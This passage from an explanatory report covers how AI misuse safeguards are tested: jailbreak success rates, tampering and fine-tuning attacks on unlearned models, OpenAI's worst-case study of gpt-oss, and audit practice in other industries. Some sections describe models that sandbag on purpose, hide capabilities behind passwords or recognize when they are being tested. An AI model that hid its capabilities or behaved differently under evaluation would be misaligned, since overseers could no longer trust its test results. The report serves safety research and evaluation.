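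An attack success rate of 1% is not very reassuring, because someone who can retry 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, and 10 in every million are dangerous. At a 1% success rate, 100 of those 10,000 dangerous requests would get through every day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million failed attempts in a row. An automated attack might make that many attempts, but human red-teamers couldn't.

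The rule also holds only if the tester's attempts resemble the real ones. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks when it tried 1,000 random combinations from an attack toolkit on GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule at most about 0.3% of such combinations would work. That limit doesn't apply to an expert who studies the model's replies and adjusts. The attempts may also not be independent. If a program generates 300 variations on one bad idea, the 300 failures are little more evidence of safety than a single failure would be.

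The risk is higher when attackers share what they find. Suppose each of 2,000 attackers has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. There is an 86% chance that at least one of them finds it, and if that person publishes it, all 2,000 have it. The rule is therefore useful for estimating how often a safeguard fails on ordinary dangerous requests, or on one fixed kind of attack. For universal jailbreaks, the effort needed for the first success matters more, so red teams record the hours they spend.

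### Can attacks on the weights bound attacks by prompt?

As with the relearning test, a strong attack on the weights might cover the prompts that testers can't try. Che and colleagues checked this by comparing prompt attacks with tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations.

They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and saved eight versions from each, then added one model published by other researchers, for 65 in all. They attacked every model in 11 ways, five with prompts and six with tampering, and measured its scores on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

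| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The researchers then tested a private prompt attack from AISI that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

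This is good evidence that fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but it isn't a guarantee. One new attack raised the number of exceptions from one to five, and the next might raise it further. Most of the 65 models are successive versions from the same eight methods, so they amount to far fewer than 65 separate cases, and all of them come from one small model. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack scored higher than tampering.

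An estimate based on tampering can also be much too cautious. Representation rerouting, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, held prompt attacks to 28%, while tampering reached 66%. A developer whose hosted service doesn't allow fine-tuning would reject a useful safeguard if they looked only at the tampering result. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, seems to be the only one that held up, but its model could barely write fluent text.

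Che and colleagues also found that tampering results helped predict the results of the worst prompt attack. When they used four attacks to make the prediction, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four included tampering. This gives testers of a hosted model some reason to run both kinds of attack.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

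Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can train gpt-oss further but can't build an equally good model from scratch.

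To play that attacker, OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying, which brought its refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero. It then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity, mainly with reinforcement learning, which has a model try tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The biology version learned to use a web browser and practiced on expert data, including WMDP's questions. The cybersecurity version practiced on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

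OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its closed model, which it had judged to be below the High capability level. It also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would not have discovered this capability. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three, and it was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four more tests run by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3–5 points more than DeepSeek's model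 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. The model stayed below o3 on the hacking challenges, and every model scored 0% in the simulated networks unless it got hints. Other ways of drawing out the model's ability added at most four percentage points. Retrying would have helped more, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They think this number of attempts could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay hidden on a live system.

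According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights.

The study is a much better basis for a release than refusal rates, mainly because it describes its attacker and gives that attacker a substantial budget. Its result is still a lower bound, as Wallace and colleagues more or less acknowledge, because an attacker with more data or better tools might have done better. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools and didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

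OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is the safer direction for an error. But if developers approve each release because it is only slightly more capable than the last, they can eventually release a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

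The method used to test gpt-oss still applies to the much stronger models of late 2026, although the verdict on gpt-oss does not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also recommends testing other changes an attacker could make, such as pruning the weights, merging several models or distilling one into another. There is no agreed procedure for this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behavior under realistic tampering.

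### Models that hide what they can do

A failed attack can mislead because the tester made too little effort, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might sandbag because someone trained it to, or because it had come to pursue a goal that a low score would serve. Unlearning or refusal training might also produce a similar effect by accident.

Researchers study this with password-locked models, which hide a capability by design. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made them like this:

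1. Take a capable model and a much weaker one.
2. Train the capable model to answer well when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weaker model when it doesn't.
3. Try to restore the good answers without using the password.
4. Compare the result with the score the model gets when it sees the password.

The last step gives testers a known right answer, which they otherwise lack, so they can find out how much an elicitation method misses.

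Training on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one part of a locked subject also unlocked other parts, even when they had different passwords. Demonstrations from a subject that was never locked helped much less.

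Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because nobody can demonstrate the best work of a model that is better than any human expert. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers. It often worked, but it failed on math when the locked model imitated a model so bad at math that there were almost no right answers to reward.

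*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder task. One team at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they saw a trigger such as a password. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, it classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the underperforming ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

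Yet training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both underperforming models. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so the team couldn't use it to tell the two groups apart. This hardly matters for testing a safeguard, because the tester needs to know how much the model can do and can use the highest score without knowing why earlier scores were lower. Taylor and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers train on examples of the test task. Training on other tasks, or just training away refusals, didn't work.

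These results may be too optimistic, because a password lock is a simple rule that training could easily break. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that success on a model that is trivial to unlock is weak evidence about more capable models. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to underperform in a way that resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity tasks, although training on demonstrations quickly recovered the capability.

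OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The large gains in biology are a good sign that the model wasn't resisting training there. The small gains in cybersecurity are harder to interpret, but training on demonstrations also had little effect, and most of the failures the researchers saw looked like ordinary mistakes in using tools and managing time.

### Models that recognize a test

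A model that behaves differently in tests has to recognize them first. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, and asked each model which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

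The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real use, and all the models rated Claude's conversations as more natural. The researchers correct for part of this, but small differences between models are still uncertain.

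A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models it covers, simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's activations, so the activations contain at least some of this information even when nobody asks for it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Covert misbehavior increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

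That experiment concerned misbehavior and isn't evidence that today's models deliberately fail biology questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

Test awareness could distort safeguard results in two ways. A model may refuse more often in tests, which makes its refusal training look stronger than it is, or it may underperform, which makes its dangerous capability look smaller. Training on demonstrations is a reasonable precaution against underperformance, but it doesn't help with the extra refusals because it would change the refusal behavior being tested. To measure refusals, testers need requests that resemble real use, and they should report how easily the model can recognize those requests as a test.

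### Can a failed attack support a release?

Some critics think failed attacks can't show that a system is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger doesn't expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. In the same month, Anthropic conceded that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately funded state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible.

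A failed attack doesn't show how much capability an undiscovered method would recover. Fine-tuning with a few examples defeated unlearning that had appeared successful, and another discovery could do the same to a safeguard that looks strong today.

Defenders reply that a release needs evidence of acceptable risk, not proof of safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model could not add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, such as raising someone with no expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and tests the model on tasks that represent them. If the model fails these tasks, it is unlikely to manage anything harder. The developer also records what would defeat the argument, watches for new kinds of attack after release and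 revises the case if one appears.

The easy tasks provide a margin of safety. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar practice, in which developers investigate further when a model's score is near a threshold. It also acknowledges that future models may have capabilities that undermine the tests.

The best available guide to how large a model's safety margin should be is how much capability past attacks have recovered, because developers can't predict attacks as well as engineers can predict the loads on a building. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods. With the best version of each, prompt attacks raised benchmark scores by 1 to 14 percentage points, and tampering raised them by 8 to 47. A 15-point margin would have covered every prompt attack they tried, but it would have covered tampering for only one of the eight methods. These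 numbers come from one small model, and a developer would need new ones for each kind of safeguard and each kind of access.

A tester can also check the attack by first running it on a model with a known hidden capability, such as a password-locked model. If the attack recovers none of that capability, its failure on the real model is not evidence of safety.

Krueger is right that none of this proves safety, but the defenders have a good case for hosted models that stay far below a dangerous capability level despite strong attacks. Developers can catch new attack methods by repeating the tests, and can still respond to them. The case is much weaker for open-weight models near the threshold, because developers can't recall them after release. The argument for releasing them therefore has to account for methods that attackers will discover years later.

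## What can be learned from safety audits in other high-risk industries?

Other industries also rely on protections that are rarely needed, such as a shutdown valve in a chemical plant or the guards at a nuclear site. A year without incidents is weak evidence that these protections work, because there may have been nothing to stop. Engineers, regulators and auditors therefore test them deliberately. Some of their methods would work well for AI safeguards, though the failure probabilities they calculate mostly don't apply to AI.

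### Proof tests in chemical plants

An automatic shutdown system usually has a sensor that detects a dangerous condition such as high pressure, a logic unit that determines whether a shutdown is needed, and a valve that closes. The valve may stay open for years, and nobody will notice if it has stuck. Operators therefore run regular proof tests, in which they trigger the system on purpose and check that the valve closes.

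*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure may shut the plant down for no reason, which everyone notices. A dangerous failure can stop the system from acting when it has to, and it may stay hidden. The likelihood that a hidden failure has occurred grows with the time since the last test.

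For systems that have to act no more than about once a year, HSE gives a simple approximation:

average probability of failure on demand = rate of dangerous failures × time between tests / 2

The probability that a safety component has failed unnoticed is close to zero just after a test and climbs steadily until the next one, so the average is half the final value. Suppose a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and the operator tests it annually. It will fail 1% of the time when it is needed. If the sensor adds 0.5% and the logic unit 0.1%, the whole system will fail 1.6% of the time, or about once in every 60 times it is needed. Testing the whole system every six months would halve this to 0.8%, or once in 125.

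The international standard IEC 61508 sorts such probabilities into four safety integrity levels. A system at the lowest level makes an accident 10 to 100 times rarer, and one at the highest level 10,000 to 100,000 times rarer (Green, 2016, *Proof Testing*). Testing the example system twice a year would raise it from the lowest level to the next.

The calculation assumes that the test finds every fault, but *Proof Testing … the Challenges* (Bell and Main, 2012) also discusses imperfect tests. Suppose the annual test misses one in ten of the valve's faults, and the valve stays in service for 20 years. The detectable faults contribute 0.018 × 1 / 2, or 0.9%, to the chance of failure. The others build up over all 20 years and contribute 0.002 × 20 / 2, or 2%. The total is 2.9%, which makes the valve nearly three times as likely to fail as the operator thinks.

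A developer could run proof tests on a live AI service by sending it known dangerous requests at regular intervals, first through the whole system and then through each safeguard alone. False alarms correspond to safe failures, which get noticed because blocked users complain. Nobody would complain about a dangerous failure, such as a software update that sends some traffic around the output filter. Developers need to keep changing the test requests, since a fixed set will miss the same weaknesses every time.

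The failure probabilities are harder to apply to AI safeguards because they describe hardware that breaks at random. Green lists a separate requirement for systematic faults, such as design mistakes, which cause a failure whenever certain conditions arise. A jailbreak exploits a systematic fault, so a developer whose filter blocks 99% of test requests can't claim a failure probability of 1 in 100 in the standard's sense.

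AI safeguards also have to act much more often. If a service receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day, even a filter at the top of the highest level, which fails once in 100,000 times, would let one through about every ten days. HSE explains that engineers rate systems in constant demand by failures per hour rather than per use. Developers could estimate the number of dangerous answers per day, which would be more informative to the public than the percentage blocked.

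### When two layers share a weakness

Chemical plants rarely depend on a single protective system because any one system can fail, and AI developers combine refusal training with filters for the same reason. If two layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a power cut that disables both. The common cause defeats both layers 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each layer also fails for its own reasons 9% of the time, and those failures coincide 0.81% of the time (0.09 × 0.09). Together the layers fail about 1.8% of the time, almost twice as often as the developer would expect. With p for each layer's failure rate and s for the share of failures with a common cause:

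both fail ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

| Each layer fails | Share with a common cause | Both fail if independent | Both fail with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.11% |

Common causes of failure matter more as the layers get better. When each layer fails once in 100 times, the same 10% share of common-cause failures makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently. At that point, removing a shared weakness reduces the risk of joint failure more than improving either layer does.

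Refusal training and filters could easily share weaknesses. A developer may train both on the same collection of jailbreaks or from the same written rules, and both will then miss whatever that material leaves out. Anthropic's newest filter starts with a probe that reads the model's activations, so a prompt that the model misinterprets might also cause the probe to make an error.

Testers can check whether two safeguard layers share a weakness by running the same attacks against each layer separately and then against both together. If 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the refusal training and 100 get past the filter, about 10 should get past both if the layers fail independently. If 50 do, the layers share a weakness, and the developer can look for it by studying the attacks that defeated both.

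To keep safeguards from failing together, HSE recommends using different technologies, separating them physically, and keeping their power supplies, maintenance and testing independent. A developer could build the filter on a different model, have another team write its training examples, and have separate red teams test it. These steps would help, but the formula would still be too optimistic for AI because attackers deliberately search for a single request that gets past every safeguard, whereas hardware failures coincide by accident.

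### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at nuclear plants against an attacker it has defined in advance. This design-basis threat specifies the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how an inspection works:

1. Inspectors walk around the site, study its defenses and play out attacks on a model of the plant.
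2. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they write attack scenarios aimed at the site's suspected weaknesses.
3. A mock attack force tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Its weapons and explosives are simulations.
4. One group of guards fights off the attack while the normal guard force goes on protecting the real plant.

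Inspectors do this at each site every three years, usually with two exercises. In 2025 they ran 33 exercises, including two at a plant that makes nuclear fuel, and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. An exercise is marginal if the guards prevent the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but only after the attackers have knocked out part of it.

Two failures in 33 is a rate of 6%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. This failure rate also isn't the chance that a real attack would succeed, since the inspectors choose scenarios that probe weak points. Exercises are valuable mainly because they identify weaknesses the plant can fix. The NRC rated all the findings from failed exercises between 2018 and 2025 as having very low security significance. Outsiders can't check those ratings because the details are in a nonpublic annex.

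The closest AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) mock attacks on nuclear plants is a red team with inside access. The nuclear program has two features that AI testing often lacks. The regulator chooses the attacker, so a plant's owner can't pick a weak one. The NRC can also rule an exercise "indeterminate" if something went badly wrong with the exercise itself. An AI red team could use the same verdict when broken software or a misconfigured filter, rather than the safeguard, stopped its attack.

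After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop running its own exercises and instead observe a single one conducted by the plant's operator. This should cost less, but experience at airports suggests that defenders who test themselves get results that overstate how well they perform.

### Covert tests at airports

In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry weapons and fake explosives through airport checkpoints. Screeners missed the items in 67 of 70 tests, according to an ABC News report summarized by Fortune (2015). In one test, an alarm went off, but the officer who patted the tester down did not find the fake explosive taped to his back.

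The department never published this figure. GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015) reports that the secretary of homeland security called the results classified and did not confirm it. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests* reports that officials confirmed it to CNN. The result comes from 70 tests, so it is consistent with screeners catching anywhere from 1% to 12% of such items.

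*TSA* (Roth, 2015), the testimony to Congress by the department's inspector general, gives more reliable details of what seems to be the same round of tests. News reports mentioned dozens of airports, but Roth put the number at eight, with consistent results at all of them. The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so unusual skill can't explain the failures. They tested the checkpoint as a whole and found faults in the technology, the procedures and the screeners' work. Some layers of security were missing.

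Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* contrasted the airport results with those at nuclear sites, where only one of 23 exercises in 2014 failed. The magazine acknowledged that the methods differ, which may explain much of the gap. Nuclear guards know when an exercise is coming, so it shows how well they can perform, while a covert test shows how well airport screeners perform on an ordinary day. AI developers need both kinds of test, particularly since models can often recognize when they are being tested.

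The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also carried out roughly 6,500 covert tests of its own each year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the pass rates in these tests probably overstated how well screeners really performed.

Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, drawing on the full GAO report, explains why using local testers can make airport security tests unreliable. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. Seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize, and some used new hires or other government employees. Running thousands of tests doesn't help if the screeners know who the testers are. By the same reasoning,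 a developer's huge automated test of its own filter may be worth less than a few hundred attacks by outsiders whose methods the developer has never seen.

The TSA was also slow to fix the weaknesses that the tests found. A second report, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), found that TSA inspectors had reported nine weaknesses since 2015 and that the agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months to decide which office should start work on a fix. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) describes another round of tests, which again found weaknesses in screeners' performance and equipment. AI developers should therefore record an owner and a deadline for every jailbreak a red team finds, and have the red team retry it after the fix.

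### Testing laboratory filters and company controls

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so that air leaks inward, and pass the exhaust through fine filters. Before such a laboratory opens, engineers check that both protections work. They repeat the checks after major changes and usually once a year. They also switch off equipment such as an exhaust fan to make sure that air doesn't flow out when something breaks.

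This last check has a counterpart in AI. If a filter crashes or responds too slowly, the service can either withhold the answer or send it unfiltered. A tester can find out which it does by switching the filter off, which takes minutes and needs no jailbreak.

Engineers test a laboratory's air filters with a harmless mist instead of a pathogen. Physics supports this substitution. Particles about 0.3 micrometers across are close to the hardest size for these filters to catch, so a filter that stops them will stop larger and smaller ones at least as well. AI benchmarks such as WMDP also replace dangerous questions with safer ones, but no comparable theory shows that a model that fails the safer questions will fail the dangerous ones.

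A laboratory's air filters can work perfectly while a pathogen escapes another way. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near the Pirbright laboratories in England, and investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains. AI developers similarly need to test routes that their filters don't cover, such as an old version of the model that is still online.

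Financial auditors have a method that would suit AI safeguards that depend on people. For example, a company might require a second manager to approve every large payment. Auditors first test the design of this control by asking whether it would prevent fraud if everyone followed it. They then test its operation by checking a sample of payments from the whole year to see whether a second manager really approved each one. The control might fail the first test because the rule doesn't cover large payments split into small amounts, or the second because managers approve whatever they receive without reading it.

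The method is a better test of account controls than capability benchmarks are. Suppose a developer gives verified biologists a model with looser safeguards. An auditor would first ask whether the verification would stop an impostor, then repeat the checks on 25 approved accounts chosen at random. If all 25 were sound, up to 11% of all approved accounts could still be unsound at the usual 95% confidence level, so a developer that wanted a stricter guarantee would need a much larger sample.

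Auditors make mistakes too. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors' work. Its inspectors regularly find audits in which the auditor approved a company's accounts or controls without enough evidence.

### Where safety cases come from

The safety case developed in industries where one failure could kill many people. British nuclear operators were already writing safety cases when Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The crew had switched the platform's firefighting pumps to manual control to protect divers, so the pumps didn't start automatically. A public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator prepare a safety case, and the UK made this compulsory in 1992.

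The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, estimate the risks and show that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator has to accept this safety case before the operator can start, and the operator has to revise it when the installation changes. In the safety case, the operator has to explain why the platform's fire pumps will work during a fire, whereas a checklist would only record whether the platform has them. Having to explain this should lead someone to ask what happens to the pumps while divers are in the water.

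Safety cases would suit AI because nobody knows enough yet to write a good checklist. Researchers have begun to write them for safeguards against misuse. But a long safety case can still be poorly argued. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a year without a known attack as evidence that its filters work. Someone outside the company therefore has to read the case and look for what is missing.

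### Who should run the tests?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined who conducts audits in nine high-risk fields, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and financial reporting. It found that public bodies are more involved when the information is more sensitive, a company's claims cost more to check, the risk is more uncertain, and the possible harm to outsiders is greater. They are also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do most of this and the public body oversees them.

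Advanced AI scores high on most of these. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need inside access. Private firms, supervised by a public body, could audit governance and security and run tests that only require sending prompts. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

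The recommendation is sensible, but the study can't show that it would work, because Stein and colleagues describe how nine industries divide the job without measuring whether their audits are effective. They assume that a system works well when the auditor suits the conditions. In the airport tests, a government agency overstated its own performance and a private contractor helped to reveal it, so public ownership isn't enough. In that case, the tester's independence from the people under test mattered more than whether the tester was public or private.

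The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) relies more on private auditors. Independent experts would check developers' safety and security claims using information the public can't see, such as training records, the model's internal workings and interviews with staff. They would audit the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which the public product's filters don't cover.

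Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit proves. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which requires deeper access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditors. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Passing a first-level audit therefore proves much less than people would assume from the word "audited".

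Brundage and colleagues also borrow from finance. A body modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer's staff, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. How to pay auditors remains unsolved, because an auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Some of them work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

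### How far does the comparison hold?

Engineers at a chemical plant can estimate how often a valve will stick because they have records of many similar valves. AI developers have no such records for their safeguards. Each new model is a different product, and a developer may never learn that someone used an answer to cause harm. Incident reports and repeated tests could supply some of the missing data, but for now a precise failure probability for an AI safeguard is mostly guesswork.

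AI systems also change too quickly for the timetables of other industries. A nuclear site can go three years between mock attacks because its layout changes little. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, repeat tests after a new release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Other industries already retest after major changes, so AI auditing differs mainly in speed and cost.

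A more basic objection is that valves are passive, while someone who wants help with a weapon will study the filter and adjust, so results from valve tests may be a poor guide. Defenders of the comparison can reply that security testing in other industries also deals with adaptive attackers. Nuclear inspectors plan their mock attacks around each site's weak points, and Roth told Congress that a terrorist has to succeed only once, while the TSA must catch every real threat.

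Independent testers, a clear description of the assumed attacker, and retesting after repairs are all useful against someone who adapts. But an attacker at an airport risks arrest on the first attempt and can't quickly repeat a success at many other airports, while a chatbot user can try again from home with a new account and then post a working jailbreak for everyone. Passing a few exercises every three years is therefore much weaker evidence for a filter than for a guard force.

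Test results can also be dangerous if they leak. A red team's report on an AI model may contain both a working jailbreak and the dangerous answers it produced. The NRC and the TSA have the same problem and keep their detailed results secret, but secrecy can prevent repairs. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that after a recent round of covert airport tests, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, the agency still hadn't formally responded. An AI developer should decide before testing who may see the results, and must include the engineers who can repair the safeguard.

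## How do test results lead to a decision to release?

A developer with a red-team report, a benchmark score and a false-alarm rate still has to decide whether to release the model. That decision requires a standard to compare the results with and someone with the authority to refuse release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a procedure for making it, and some of its staff have helped work through a numerical example. OpenAI's practice in late 2026 looks fairly similar to the procedure, but its public documents contain no comparable numbers.

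### Five steps from a requirement to a verdict

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a usage rule, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a claim about the safeguards, for example that they must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The claim should also cover which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
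2. **List the safeguards.** System safeguards stop someone who is using the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
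4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were good enough at launch.
5. **Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shares it with relevant outsiders for criticism, and possibly publishes a redacted version.

Maintenance safeguards are easy to neglect because they contribute little on launch day. Besides real-time classifiers and access controls, a risk report by Anthropic includes several measures that seem to be maintenance safeguards, such as a bug bounty program, threat intelligence and rapid response.

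The developer has to write both the requirement and the description of the attacker before seeing the results. The procedure does not cover protection against theft of model weights, so a hosted service that passes all five steps still needs a separate security assessment.

The fifth step is the hardest because the AI Security Institute doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute asks which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. It proposes answering these questions with a safety case, like those used in the nuclear and offshore industries.

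### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could make this argument for an AI assistant. The developer has to show that the expected harm from the safeguarded assistant is below a threshold, T, which could be measured in deaths or financial damage per year. Capability tests have already shown that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the argument depends on the safeguards.

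The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of an attack. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer records how long this takes. Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the pre-mitigation assistant's answer. Each red-teamer's results form a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, for example, their curve will stay near zero until then and rise sharply afterward.

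Account bans need a separate test because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that time determines the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

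Clymer and colleagues also try to make sure the red team wants to succeed. Contractors get a bonus for results that raise the estimated risk, and they own no shares in the developer. Members of the public in the bug bounty earn money only when they get a request fulfilled. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order, so this part of the test probably makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

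The developer then puts the red team's results into an uplift model, which is a calculation of how much harm the assistant adds. It needs two more kinds of information. One is the chance that a novice succeeds after working for a given time, both with no assistant and with an unsafeguarded one. The other is how long novices are willing to keep trying. The expected harm per year is then:

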